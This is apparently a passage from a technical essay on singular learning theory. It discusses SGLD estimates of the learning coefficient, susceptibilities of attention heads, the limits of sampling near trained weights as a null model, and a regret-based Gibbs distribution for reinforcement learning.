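For example, suppose a model has one weight w and is trained on equal amounts of two kinds of text, with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². The overall loss is ½(w² + 1), so the trained weight is 0 and the samples have variance 1/β. If we take φ = w and add more of the first kind of text, ΔL is −w and χ is 1/β. Multiplying χ by β gives a predicted shift of 1 per unit of added text, so replacing a tenth of the data with the first kind should move the weight to 0.1, the new minimum.

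Baker and colleagues studied a transformer with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads. For each head, φ was the rise in loss when only that head's weights varied. They calculated susceptibilities for thousands of individual tokens and looked for the main patterns across heads. A single pattern accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the heads in a layer responded to most text in similar ways. The analysis still separated the induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, from heads that predict common phrases. Earlier studies by several of the same authors had already identified these groups, so the result is a useful but not fully independent check on the method. It shows that this model has these two groups of heads, but not whether most models with the same loss would.

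### How far to trust the samplers

For most networks nobody knows the true learning coefficient, so a wrong estimate is hard to detect. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) therefore tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, for which the exact values are known. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but many runs of plain SGLD broke down at those step sizes. Versions that rescale each weight's gradient, as RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

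Existing proofs that SGLD converges don't apply to these networks, because they assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the weights. In the two-weight network from earlier, with loss ½(ab − 1)², the gradient at a = b = x grows like x³. If εβ is 0.01, a sampler that reaches x = 21 jumps to about −25, then to 55, then to −763. The pull towards w* makes the sampler less likely to get that far out but doesn't rule it out.

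Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested a small language model with four attention layers. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version of SGLD failed visibly, but plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong value with no warning.

Urdshals and colleagues used compression as an independent check on λ estimates for larger models. They estimated λ for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and measured how coarsely they could round the weights before the loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher λ were harder to compress, and the relationship was close to linear for much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates reflect a real property of the models, though both measurements could differ from the true λ in the same way.

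*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that in Pythia-1B, SGLD with standard settings moves each weight by several times its typical size and changes the model's predictions. The samples then no longer describe the trained model. Raising γ enough to prevent this makes the samples follow the Gaussian around w*, almost regardless of the loss.

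The researchers instead drew weights from narrow Gaussians around the trained weights and discarded draws that changed the predictions by more than 0.02 nats or broke a few similar limits. Nearly all draws passed when the weights moved by about 2.5% of their typical size. At that scale, however, a quadratic formula predicted the average rise in loss to within 0.04%, so sampling within these limits revealed almost nothing beyond the curvature of the loss.

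Ji and colleagues also estimated λ for each of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward layers, and compared the estimates with the effect of switching each component off. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of nested brackets, but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

### Samples from the region that training chose

The main objection to all of these methods is that local samples stay in the region where training ended. In the two-weight network with γ = 100 and a very large β, gradient flow from small weights ends near a = b = 1, and samples around that solution have an imbalance D = a² − b² of 0 ± 0.3. Training from a = 3 and b = 0 ends at a = 3.02 and b = 0.33, and samples around that solution have a D of 9 ± 0.6.

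Each network's imbalance looks typical among the samples drawn around that network, even though the starting weights determined the imbalance. The learning coefficient cannot distinguish these networks, because it is 1/2 at every solution.

The same would happen with outlier coordinates. A rotation can remove the outliers from a transformer trained with Adam without changing the function it computes, but it changes each weight by about 1.4 times its typical size. If samples move weights by only 2.5%, they all keep the outliers. A kurtosis in the hundreds would then be typical under the local null model, whereas the global one predicts about 3.

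The sampler is pulled towards w* because, without that pull, it would take far too long to converge for a large network. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that gradient descent with the right kind of noise eventually reaches the same distribution over weights from any starting point, whereas noiseless training can get stuck in a local minimum.

Researchers in this field openly acknowledge that they sample only near weights reached by training. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as a separate Bayesian model. This is a sensible way to study a particular network, but the resulting distributions lack the independence from training that a null model needs.

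Local samples can still show which directions the loss fixes at the trained solution. In the two-weight network, the product ab hardly varies among samples around either solution, while the ratio a/b varies. The samples correctly identify the product as what the task requires, even though each set covers only a small part of the curve. If a property varies among the samples while the function stays the same, it cannot be forced structure. But a property that stays constant isn't necessarily forced, since it may just be hard to change from the trained solution.

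Ji and colleagues' work shows that redundancy is one complication. Suppose a network with weights a and b outputs a + b − ab, the target is 1, and both weights are 1. Changing either weight alone never affects the output, so each looks unconstrained, but setting both to 0 changes the output to 0. Researchers therefore have to vary the parts of a model together as well as separately.

The other complication is that Pythia-1B has no clear boundary between fixed and free directions. Curvatures range continuously from steep to flat, and the number of directions that count as fixed by the loss depends on β and on how far the weights may move. When β increased a hundredfold, the estimated number rose about 16-fold, so researchers who report a number also need to report the β they used.

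Wang and colleagues provide a different kind of support for local sampling by showing that samples from one small region can predict how new training runs turn out. They sampled around their original reward model, calculated how each training pair affected its loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs, and used these effects to reweight the training data. Training again on the reweighted data raised accuracy on the Hard pairs by 14.2 percentage points. The same data weights also worked for models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters from the same family.

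This is a real test because the new runs could have reached a different solution. But they used the same kind of training as the original run, so their success doesn't show that other algorithms would find the same structure. Sampling around networks trained with Adam, Muon and SGD would be more informative. If a property stayed fixed around some of these networks but was absent around others with the same loss, that would show the task doesn't require it.

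### When the model generates its own training data

Pretraining text exists before the model, so every weight setting has a definite loss on it. Many language models then go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After this, loss on the pretraining text no longer describes what the model learned to do, and the new training data came from earlier versions of the model.

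Suppose a checker gives full marks to two styles of proof for a mathematical problem. One training run happens to find the first style early and soon produces nothing else. If the null model requires low loss on the successful answers from that run, all of its networks will tend to produce the first style, and that style will seem to be required by the task. If the run had found the second style first, the second style would seem to be required instead.

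A better constraint uses the score itself. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) defines the regret G(w) of a weight setting w as the highest average reward that any weight setting can achieve minus the average reward that w achieves. Once the environment and the reward are fixed, G(w) depends only on w, regardless of what happened during training. Replacing L(w) with G(w) gives a Gibbs distribution for reinforcement learning, which would contain both styles in the proof example.

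Elliott and colleagues tested this idea on an agent that searches for cheese in a small grid. In about a third of the episodes, the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agent first learned to move up and left at random, then to head reliably for the top-left region, and finally to go straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated learning coefficient rose. This resembles the trade-off in the Gibbs distribution, where a solution with a higher λ becomes typical only when its advantage is large enough. The estimates are local, though, so they describe only the policies that training passed through.

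Estimating regret from the data of a training run brings some of the dependence back. Earlier versions of the model produced the data, so Elliott and colleagues multiply each result by the ratio of the actions' probability under the candidate weights to their probability under the version that took them. This is correct on average but can be very unreliable for long sequences. If a candidate gives each of an answer's 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher, the answer counts about 21,000 times as much, and if each probability is 1% lower, the answer counts for almost nothing. When a candidate writes answers unlike any in the data, the data contain no information about its score. A sampler could avoid this by generating new answers with each candidate and scoring them, but each step would take much more computation.

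Regret depends on the training run if the reward does. Some developers collect new human judgements on the current model's answers and update the reward model during training. Some also penalise the model for moving away from its pretrained version. The quantity that training maximised then can't be defined separately from that run. A researcher can freeze the final reward model and use it as the constraint, but it may be a poor proxy for the task. If the frozen reward model gives higher scores to long answers, as the original one in Wang and colleagues' experiment did, nearly every network in the null model will write long answers.
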